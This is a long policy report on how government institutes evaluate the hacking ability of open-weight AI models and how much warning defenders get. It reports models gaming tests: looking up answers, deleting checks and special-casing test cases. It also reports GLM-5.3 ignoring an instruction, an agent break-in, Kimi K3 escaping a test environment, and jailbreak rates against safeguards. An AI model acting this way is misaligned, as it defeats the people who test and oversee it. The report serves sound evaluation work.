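CAISI limited GLM-5.2 to one million weighted tokens on its hacking puzzles, which allowed a run to process many more than a million actual tokens. CAISI counts output tokens in full, new input at 23 percent and all input at a further 2 percent, because an agent rereads the same text many times and rereading takes little compute. A run with 300,000 output tokens, a million tokens of new input and 20 million of total input would count as about 930,000 weighted tokens. A determined attacker could still use more, so agencies should ideally test at several token limits to see whether performance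 is still rising.

The harness can matter as much as the budget. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders to submit partial work and keep going, GPT-5.5 gained limited control of V8's memory on 22 flaws, up from 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended when the connection to Google's service failed. CAISI ran its own version of ExploitBench with reminders on, but scores for the same model can still differ between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in the July report and 24 percent on the same benchmark in the joint report on Kimi K3.

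Leaked test questions can raise scores, because a model that saw the questions in training may reproduce answers it could not have worked out. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any results and included two that are hard to train on, PortBench and a largely private set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on PortBench against 60 for Opus 4.6, and 46 against 63 on ARC-AGI-2. On GPQA-Diamond, which is public, the two models were one point apart. Leaked questions could explain this pattern, but so could DeepSeek's choice of flattering benchmarks or a real weakness at the kind of work the private tests require. Whichever explanation is right, private tests protect against both leaked questions and selective choice of benchmarks.

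Models also cheat during the test. In late 2025 CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating, and had people verify the results. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, GPT-5 found answers online three times and OpenAI's o3 did so once. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks without properly fixing the bug. For example, it deleted a check in the code or added special handling for the test cases. In another benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grading program accepted the result.

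CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. Five cases in 498 would raise a score by only one percentage point. The effect can be larger on a short test with loopholes, such as CAISI's 15-task version of CVE-Bench, where several models found the same loopholes. Only the two newer and more capable OpenAI models successfully looked up answers on Cybench, so cheating may also widen the apparent gap between strong and weak models. Testers can block internet access and repair loopholes, but they have to read the test records to find the loopholes.

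Sometimes a score for a whole subject depends on one benchmark. CAISI's combined hacking score for Kimi K3 uses only ExploitBench, so the institutes gave it a wider margin of error. Even several benchmarks can miss a weakness. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking as similar to Opus 4.6's on its combined scale, which did not include The Last Ones. On that network, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, compared with the 16 that UK AISI had reported for Opus 4.6. Irregular independently found that GLM-5.2 had comparable skill on short technical tasks but solved none of the long attack scenarios, where Opus 4.6 did better. Easier tests can also overstate a model's ability. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next release, beat Claude Fable 5 on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, but trailed it on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CyberGym mainly checks whether a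 model can make the software crash, which is near the bottom of ExploitBench's ladder.

The language of a test can change the result too. When CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking for political censorship, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. An agency that plans to use a model in several languages should test it in each.

CAISI ran the ability tests on versions of three closed models, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, without their developers' outer safeguards, such as filters. This is the right choice for measuring how much the models can do, but it means that the comparison of 21.4 with 57.2 is between a model that anyone could download and a version of Mythos Preview that the public could not use. For somebody planning an attack, the practical difference between GLM-5.2 and a public closed model may be smaller than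 the gap in ability scores, because the closed model's filters will block some of the work. For the safeguard tests, CAISI switched the closed models' filters back on and added none to the open models, leaving them as they would be if a user hosted them.

None of these benchmarks measures what a person can do with the model's help. A beginner may not know what to ask, and an expert may help the model through steps it would fail alone. In late 2026, NIST opened a draft guide on measuring this effect, called uplift, for public comment until 22 February 2027.

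### Hosting very large models

To test an open-weight model, CAISI needs enough suitable computers to run it. On 24 February 2026 it began asking companies whether they could host such models for it, through a NIST notice titled *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026). CAISI wanted hosts to have new models running within the first few business days after release and to keep no record of its questions or the models' answers. It also asked for a checklist to confirm that each model was working correctly, including its reasoning and use of tools.

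On 10 March NIST revised the notice and added harder requirements. The company would have to handle large volumes of text and many requests at once. It would also have to let CAISI send text to a model without the usual chat formatting and run its own programs directly on the chips, which could include fine-tuning a model. All the equipment and data would have to stay in the United States. The notice was market research and did not commit NIST to buying anything, but NIST expected to award a contract by the end of June 2026.

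The computing for a single benchmark may not cost much. Lee and Brumley ran each of their 41 tasks three times in the standard set-up. At their average cost per run, that comes to about $800 for GLM-5.1 (the predecessor of GLM-5.2) and about $25,000 for Mythos Preview. Those are prices for hosted models, so they leave out what an agency would spend on setting up its own copy of a model.

Kimi K3's size made this arrangement more difficult. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Thunder Compute reports that the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even in the compressed form Moonshot released, and that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for serving the model to customers. A test team has fewer users than a commercial service, but its tests are unusually long. Ten attempts at The Last Ones can use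 up to a billion tokens.

UK AISI and CAISI first published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so they had probably tested a copy that somebody else was hosting. They ran only a selection of hacking tests, and gave the model's hosting set-up as the reason. Their report therefore has no scores for biology, resistance to hijacking or general ability. They would need to test these before anyone could compare Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 on more than hacking.

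## How much warning governments get

The capability gap between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. When a closed model becomes good at hacking, software makers, banks and hospitals can fix their systems before anyone can download a model with the same skill. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the institute's first public estimate of the gap in hacking ability.

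### Measuring the gap

UK AISI measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding the leading closed model that scored about the same and counting the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

Each of the 70 short tasks tested a particular skill, such as breaking into a website, attacking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical job but little experience of security. Another 25 call for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A limit that low can understate a model's ability, so UK AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million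 tokens per task. The closest matches were the same closed models.

UK AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, including The Last Ones, where each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which puts it just under seven months behind.

UK AISI puts the gap between open-weight and leading models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other model in the study. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but more than seven months behind on long attacks. The longer lag shows in its results on The Last Ones, where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model that was seven months older and not a leading one for hacking. Defenders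 have to prepare for the best open-weight model, so 4 to 7 months is still the right range for planning.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs on the simulated network for the price of one Opus run, but the extra runs would help only with tasks that DeepSeek sometimes completes. UK AISI rented the open-weight models from other hosts, so real costs may differ from the advertised prices.

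UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of them. It also treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has only a few. When a model stalls halfway through a network, the result doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

A more basic limit is that the estimate only measures past gaps. *How far behind are open models* gives the example of DeepSeek R1, which matched OpenAI's o1-preview 4.3 months after that model came out, and asks which date the 4.3 months should describe. Similarly, UK AISI's four-month figure is the time open-weight models took to reach the frontier of February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured, and the institute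 warned that its figure did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them.

The forum discussion also describes a bias in this kind of measurement. The first model to pass a given score often does so partly by luck. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early pass and makes the gap look longer than it is.

### Newer estimates and other subjects

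Two estimates made after July differ on how far behind GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at 6 to 7 months, using an index of hacking tests from the research group Epoch AI. NIST estimated about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), a Reuters story. The two estimates used different tests, so Barry's higher figure is not evidence that the gap has widened since July. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

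The gap also depends on the task. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 was already in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding one common kind of website flaw, which lets a user open other people's records by changing a number in a request. Mythos Preview was then ten weeks old. The gap was much longer for extended attacks. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete some of its multi-stage scenarios, eight months after it first saw that progression in closed models with GPT-5.2.

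Lyptus Research measured AI models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a human would need. According to the news site The Decoder, that length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. Open models could therefore handle tasks about half as long, or roughly an hour and a half when the best closed models managed three hours. But when Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, its limit rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, an increase that would take about ten months at the measured pace. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could close the whole gap by paying for them.

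These hacking figures don't apply to biology, and UK AISI says its own should not be used for other subjects. Frontier models first outperformed PhD-level biologists on UK AISI's open-ended questions at the start of 2024, and by late that year they could write workable instructions for some laboratory procedures. Unless open-weight models trail by much more in biology than in hacking, they have probably reached those levels already, and governments no longer have time to prepare in advance. UK AISI also found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using only the internet. Carrying out the procedure still takes materials and practical skill, so a model that writes good instructions is less immediately useful than one that produces a working attack program. But a software company can fix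 a flaw in days, while a new vaccine or a system for screening DNA orders takes far longer to develop.

### Assessment delays

Governments also need to know when an open-weight model has closed the gap, which depends on how fast they can test new releases. The table shows the assessment delay for three 2026 models, counted both from the day the developer announced or offered the model and from the day it released the weights.

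| Model | Assessor | Announced or offered | Weights | Assessment published | Delay from announcement | Delay from weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 16 June | 16 June | 17 July | 31 days | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 16 July | Due by 27 July | 23 July | 7 days | 4 days before the deadline |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | 14 August | 25 or 28 August | 17 September | 34 days | 20 or 23 days |
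| GLM-5.2 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 16 June | 16 June | 2 October | 108 days | 108 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 14 August | 25 or 28 August | 30 October | 77 days | 63 or 66 days |

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, which would make the delay 22 days, but it cites Z.ai's stock-market value as of 17 July, so the published version must date from then or later. NIST gives 14 August as the release date of GLM-5.3. Z.ai had promised to release the weights two weeks later, which would be 28 August, but accounts differ on whether they appeared then or on 25 August.

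CAISI has become much faster since DeepSeek R1, when its first published tests came out about eight months after the model. But even a month is too slow to influence a release, because people have copied the weights by then. Kimi K3 is the only model in the table whose test results came out before its weights. This was possible because the two institutes ran just a few hacking tests and Moonshot offered the model as a service 11 days before the deadline for releasing the weights. Z.ai gave no such notice for GLM-5.2, releasing the weights the day the model launched.

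A longer delay between testing and publication can make a finding misleading on the day it appears. On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported, based on tests of GLM-5.2, that advanced skill at writing attack programs had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. The conclusion was correct at the time of the tests, but GLM-5.3 had been available to download for about five weeks when the report was published.

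### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, Axios reported. According to KrASIA, Z.ai described the model's hacking skills in its launch post as "emergent", which usually means they appeared without specific training. But Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. This matters to governments because a developer that trains a skill on purpose can also choose to leave it out.

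According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals come with a downloaded copy. A researcher at Concordia AI, which had worked with Z.ai on a framework for managing the risks of open-weight models, said they knew of no Chinese developer before Z.ai that had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence. Z.ai had acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them afterwards.

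CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking skills on 17 September and called it the most capable open-weight model for such work so far. Some of the detail appears in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report on the study by Japan's AI Safety Institute. On ExploitBench, where a model can earn up to 16 points for each flaw in a browser engine, GLM-5.3 averaged about 9.8 in CAISI's tests, about 8.7 in Z.ai's own and 8.34 in the Japanese institute's. CAISI kept the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute made only one, which probably explains part of the difference.

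The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute found in the records that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so it could not have scored on them even with a working attack. The institute changed three settings in the harness, two on how it handled the model's earlier reasoning and one on whether it stated explicitly that the model should use its reasoning mode, and ran both models again. GLM-5.3 rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2 to 3.37. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it does not know which of them raised the scores.

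In the corrected run, GLM-5.3 reached the top level of ExploitBench on eight of the 41 flaws, and on seven of those it ran code of its own choosing. Opus 4.8 reached the top level once and GLM-5.2 never did. The full set of tasks cost about $679 and took about 74 hours of recorded running time. The institute tested the engine alone, without the other defences of a real browser. The flaws were also public, so the model may have seen working attacks on them during training.

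Anthropic's comparison is more alarming. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks by itself. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), an article on a web-hosting company's blog, gives the counts behind that claim as 50 working attacks in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a difference of six. Anthropic also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, but these failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

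Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers and governments see open weights as dangerous. That is a reason to be cautious about its choice of tests, and especially about its safeguard comparison. Its finding on ability is easier to trust because CAISI and the Japanese institute also measured a large improvement over GLM-5.2, and because Anthropic has little commercial reason to exaggerate how close a much cheaper rival has come to its own restricted model.

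GLM-5.3 still falls short in Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it completed three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none. In the successful attacks, it used one compromised application to reach internal services, built new connections through the network and coordinated work on several machines. GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's long scenarios. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, though in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests.

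Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which can reveal what the testers changed. Scores for finding flaws in well-known software are therefore a poor guide to how the model would do on a company's private code. In other tests, the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code after Irregular told it not to. This is a warning to agencies that might use the model for defence, since an agent that ignores one restriction may ignore others.

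### How defenders used the time

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 129 days later. If GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at building attacks, as Anthropic's figures suggest, defenders had a little over four months, and Z.ai's delay added about two weeks. Anthropic had expected more time. On 22 May, its paper *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) predicted that models at Mythos's level would become widely available in 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3's weights came out about three months after the paper.

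The organisations in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, had the best chance to prepare. The Council on Foreign Relations lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase among its members. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Finding a flaw protects users only once the software's maintainers fix it and the users install the fix. This includes users outside the programme, such as town councils and small hospitals.

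Publishing the fixes also creates a risk, because attackers can study a fix to learn what was wrong. Mythos Preview could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Once open-weight models can do this too, an organisation that takes a month to install updates will be exposed for most of that month. Shortening that delay will remain useful when the next model arrives, unlike a list of known flaws, which goes out of date.

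Defenders had other tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, and that OpenAI had just made its own cybersecurity model more capable and less restrictive. Open-weight models helped too. Axios, and Baptista and Chen of Reuters, reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by an OpenAI agent after safeguards stopped American models from assisting. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

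Public advice was more general. UK AISI described international warnings after the jumps in April, and pointed to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should invest in basic security and use AI in their defences. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS urged policymakers to treat the new models as a national security risk needing urgent action. This advice is sound, but a security team with thousands of unfixed flaws also has to decide which to fix first.

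Japan's AI Safety Institute proposed a more specific procedure in its October report for when a test shows that an open-weight model can newly exploit a flaw. A security team would first confirm from the test records which weakness the model used, then check whether its organisation runs the affected version, whether outsiders can reach it and whether the fix is already installed. The team would combine the answers with existing severity ratings and lists of flaws that criminals are known to exploit. The institute also warned against postponing a flaw's fix just because a model failed to exploit it in a test, since attackers can give the same model better tools. The institute has not yet tested whether the procedure leads to better decisions.

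Blanco, citing Lambert, reported that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but it does not show that the preparations worked. Attackers may have needed more time or had no use for the model. Investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran, because a self-hosted copy leaves no records with its developer. Attackers were interested in such tools. In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

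## Whether publicly funded research finds risks early

Z.ai warned the public about GLM-5.3's hacking skills 34 days before CAISI published its own tests. Taxpayers could fairly ask what the government's testers had added. Supporters of public funding reply that steady funding leads to earlier warnings over the long run, even if a company sometimes warns the public first.

### The argument for steady funding

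Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone can study an open-weight model without its developer's permission, so publicly funded researchers can look for risks that the developer missed or kept quiet about.
2. Companies spend too little on measuring risk, because they pay the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit.
3. Skilled staff, computers and tests take a long time to assemble, so they have to exist before the model that needs them.
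4. A government that pays for all this steadily will therefore learn of risks sooner than one that starts after a scare.

Whittlestone and Clark made most of this case in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), a year before Stable Diffusion came out. They wrote that AI kept surprising governments partly because officials relied on occasional meetings of experts. They wanted governments to measure AI continuously, as they do inflation and road traffic. Universities and companies could do some of the work, but governments should set the goals and keep the core data and tools, which would also build up a group of officials who understand the technology. Officials would test whatever an ordinary customer could get, without access to company secrets. With an open-weight model, that now includes the weights.

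They also predicted that if governments did nothing, surprises would lead to hurried and uninformed laws, and companies would pay for measurement that suited their commercial interests. The prediction about companies has held up fairly well. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. "Entirely" is an overstatement, since CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute have both tested Chinese models from the published weights.

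The release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 brought the subject to Congress. The next month, Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to President Biden's national security adviser and science office, urging them to act on the release of unsafe image models. She asked for controls more than research. Also that September, Clark argued at a Senate hearing on computing that universities needed public computing power to study large models themselves.

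The claim that researchers can test open-weight models without the developer's permission is the easiest to support. CAISI measured GLM-5.2's hacking skill even though Z.ai had reported no hacking results. But researchers can do this only after a model is released. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. It proposes mandatory reporting by developers and protection for whistleblowers. Research on downloaded models can't replace either measure.

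Whether companies underspend depends on the risk. Whittlestone and Clark describe a competition that Amazon ran from 2015 to 2017 to see how well robots could pick items and put them on shelves. They believe Amazon dropped it because progress was slower than the company had hoped, and everyone else lost a useful measure of progress. By contrast, banks and software makers pay for protection against hacking, so firms such as Irregular can make a living from testing models. Underspending is probably worse for risks that no customer pays to reduce, such as bias or poor safeguards in a language with few speakers.

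CAISI's history supports the claim about preparation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks. Seven months later, CAISI was still asking companies whether they could host open-weight models for it, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. Hosting problems later limited its tests of Kimi K3.

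Steady funding does not guarantee early warning, because a team may use the wrong tests. *The Closing Window* concedes that researchers have only begun to work out how AI might cause catastrophes, and that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Poor tests from a well-funded team could make a government less careful than it would be with no tests.

### Deepfakes

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, invited proposals for a programme called Media Forensics, or MediFor, in 2015. Research began in 2016, more than a year before Reddit users popularised the word "deepfake" for videos that put one person's face on another's body. DARPA paid universities and companies to build software that scores how likely it is that someone has altered a picture or video. The software looked for mismatched pixels, such as a patch whose grain comes from a different camera. It also looked for physical impossibilities,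 such as shadows that point the wrong way, and for conflicts with outside records, such as sunshine in a photograph supposedly taken during a storm. The US standards agency, NIST, ran regular competitions to measure how well the detectors worked.

In June 2018, MediFor-funded researchers at the University at Albany showed that people in early deepfakes hardly ever blinked. The software had learned faces from photographs, and most published photographs show people with their eyes open. The researchers built a detector that looked for missing blinks, but people were soon making deepfakes that blinked.

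DARPA's next programme, Semantic Forensics or SemaFor, started in 2020. It looked for errors of meaning, such as a caption that does not fit its picture, and tried to identify which tool had made a fake and whether the person using it meant to deceive. By the time Stable Diffusion came out, DARPA had funded this kind of research for about six years.

DARPA's work on detection tools is good evidence that steady funding can put people and tests in place early, but weaker evidence that the public was better protected. The first common use of deepfakes was fake pornography of real women, which spread from late 2017, before researchers had detectors aimed at it. A detector also does little for the victim, because people who share such videos often know they are fake. DARPA, a military agency, had picked the right technology years ahead, but its tools were better suited to detecting propaganda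 and forged evidence.

Open weights help researchers build detectors for fake images, because a researcher with a copy of an image generator can make as many labelled fakes as a detector needs for training. Open weights also help forgers, who can use a copy of the detector to keep adjusting a picture until it passes.

### Britain's hacking tests

In 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became UK AISI. By May 2024 the institute had reported that models could solve simple hacking problems written for school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. It published its first overview of the trend on 18 December 2025. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models completed under 9 percent of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and about half of them in 2025. That year a model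 also completed its first expert-level task, requiring up to ten years of experience.

The overview appeared nearly four months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and eight months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so anyone who took the trend seriously had time to prepare. But it came too late to be the first public warning, because the first well-known attack of this kind had already been reported. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic found the campaign in its own records, which no government institute could see. UK AISI may have warned officials privately before then.

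The size of the change was also hard to predict from those figures. UK AISI estimated that the length of some hacking tasks AI could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months, or increasing 2.8-fold over a year. Lyptus Research later estimated a doubling every 5.7 months, or a 4.3-fold increase over a year. The two measured different tasks, so UK AISI's estimate may have been right when it was made. But a bank that planned its defences around an eight-month doubling time would probably have been too slow.

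The institute also tries to help fix the problems it finds. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting past a model's safety rules, and report them to the developer. Finding one took minutes in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly 40 times as long. Developers were also strengthening their safeguards for their own reasons, and nobody has measured how much of the improvement is due to the institute. Little of it carries over to open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. Research on safeguards that resist removal is still at an early stage.

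CAISI provides a clearer example of public testers finding a danger. In 2025, after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, CAISI's staff found two new security flaws in it. By combining them with a way of hijacking the agent, an attacker could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI controlled the product and fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. Neither organisation reported that criminals had used them. If the model had been open-weight, the fix would not have reached copies already downloaded.

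### The surprise over DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry. DeepSeek had given plenty of notice. It had previewed R1 in November 2024, and in late December it had published the weights of V3, the model R1 was built on, with a detailed technical report.

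CAISI had already existed for more than a year under its original name, but it did not publish its first assessment of DeepSeek's models until 30 September 2025. By then, CAISI found, downloads of those models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. The assessment included findings that users would have wanted to know before downloading the models, above all how easily attackers could hijack agents built on them. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

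A falling share price and a president's remark show that investors and politicians were surprised, but not what government analysts knew. Some analysts may have followed DeepSeek closely without anyone senior listening. Whittlestone and Clark had worried about this, and thought their proposal was most likely to fail by producing a measurement body with no connection to decision-makers. More money might not have prevented the surprise over R1, because reading DeepSeek's reports cost almost nothing. The government lacked either a person whose job was to read them or a way for that person to reach the White House.

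### What governments spend

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget of roughly $80 million, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published on 8 November. If an experienced AI researcher costs $300,000 a year with overheads, CAISI could employ 33 of them but would have almost nothing left for computers. The British government says UK AISI has the largest testing team of any state-backed AI body.

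| Programme | Public money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year | Tests, guidance and agreements with companies |
| UK AISI | About $80 million a year | Tests, research and grants |
| Alignment Project (UK) | About £15 million at its launch in July 2025, including money from partners | Outside research on keeping AI systems under control |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $10.9 million in its first grants in 2023, partly from private donors | University research on safety |
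| Isambard-AI (UK) | About £225 million | A supercomputer in Bristol |
| National AI Research Resource (US) | $2.6 billion over six years, proposed in 2023 | Computing, data and training for researchers |

The amounts overlap because UK AISI runs the Alignment Project. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the project's aim as understanding and reducing new risks, such as AI systems that act in unintended ways or that people can no longer control. The computing projects serve every kind of AI research, only some of which concerns safety.

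Researchers need a lot of computing power to study the largest open-weight models. Few university laboratories have the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. Isambard-AI has 5,448, so a British research group could in principle run the model on just over one percent of the machine. In the United States, a government task force proposed the National AI Research Resource to give academics similar access. It would have cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, which is 43 times CAISI's allocation. The government instead began a pilot in January 2024, using computers that agencies already had and contributions from companies including Nvidia and Microsoft. The pilot helps researchers who would otherwise lack computing power, but it leaves some of them dependent on gifts from companies whose products they may want to criticise.

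A government could spend far less and still improve on the response to R1. The task was to read public releases and run a short test, which needs a few people and a modest hosting budget. The larger sums make sense for work that takes years, such as studying how a model's internal workings produce dangerous behaviour or developing reliable tests for biological risks.

### CAISI's difficulties in 2026

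Besides its money problems, CAISI has had frequent changes of leadership. In April 2026 the administration removed its new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wrote in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns used to work. The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. Stanciuc (2026) reported that Fall resigned, while Khanna cited press reports that the White House had forced him out. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director and still held the role in November, according to the Associated Press.

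In that story, two anonymous former officials also said the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

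The most serious charge is that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed sources said officials had ordered CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order. The president had signed that order on 2 June. According to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to create a classified process for measuring the hacking skills of advanced models. The head of the NSA decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

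Yet CAISI has kept publishing. Its reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out after June, the last on 17 September. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the agency's draft guide to measuring uplift.

These facts are consistent if the pause applies to American closed models. Every model assessment on NIST's list since June covers a Chinese open-weight model, and the other new items are guidance. But in late 2024, the centre published a pre-release test of an American model that it had run with its British counterpart. The new reports include American models only for comparison with the Chinese ones. The Associated Press story refers at one point to reports on "certain" AI systems, which is more accurate than its opening. The administration has not explained the policy, so this reading is an inference.

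Some results on Chinese models may also be missing. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was to study whether those models repeat Communist Party positions and, where appropriate, publish its findings. Khanna complained in August that the latest assessments no longer included this analysis.

The pause does less damage than the headlines suggest to a government interested mainly in open-weight models, because CAISI's reports on them continue. But tests of closed models also give early warning about open-weight ones. If the reports on American models stay classified, state governments, hospitals and foreign allies will lose much of that warning unless UK AISI or the developers provide it.

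### Objections to public funding

Many people think companies and private testers would find the same risks without public money, and recent events give that view a fair amount of support. Anthropic discovered the spying campaign, Z.ai itself warned about GLM-5.3, according to Axios, and Irregular tested both GLM models on long attacks that CAISI's combined hacking scale left out. Private testers can also find things that public ones miss. Khanna cites security researchers who saw Kimi K3 escape a test environment and reach the open internet in August, weeks after CAISI and UK AISI published their joint report.

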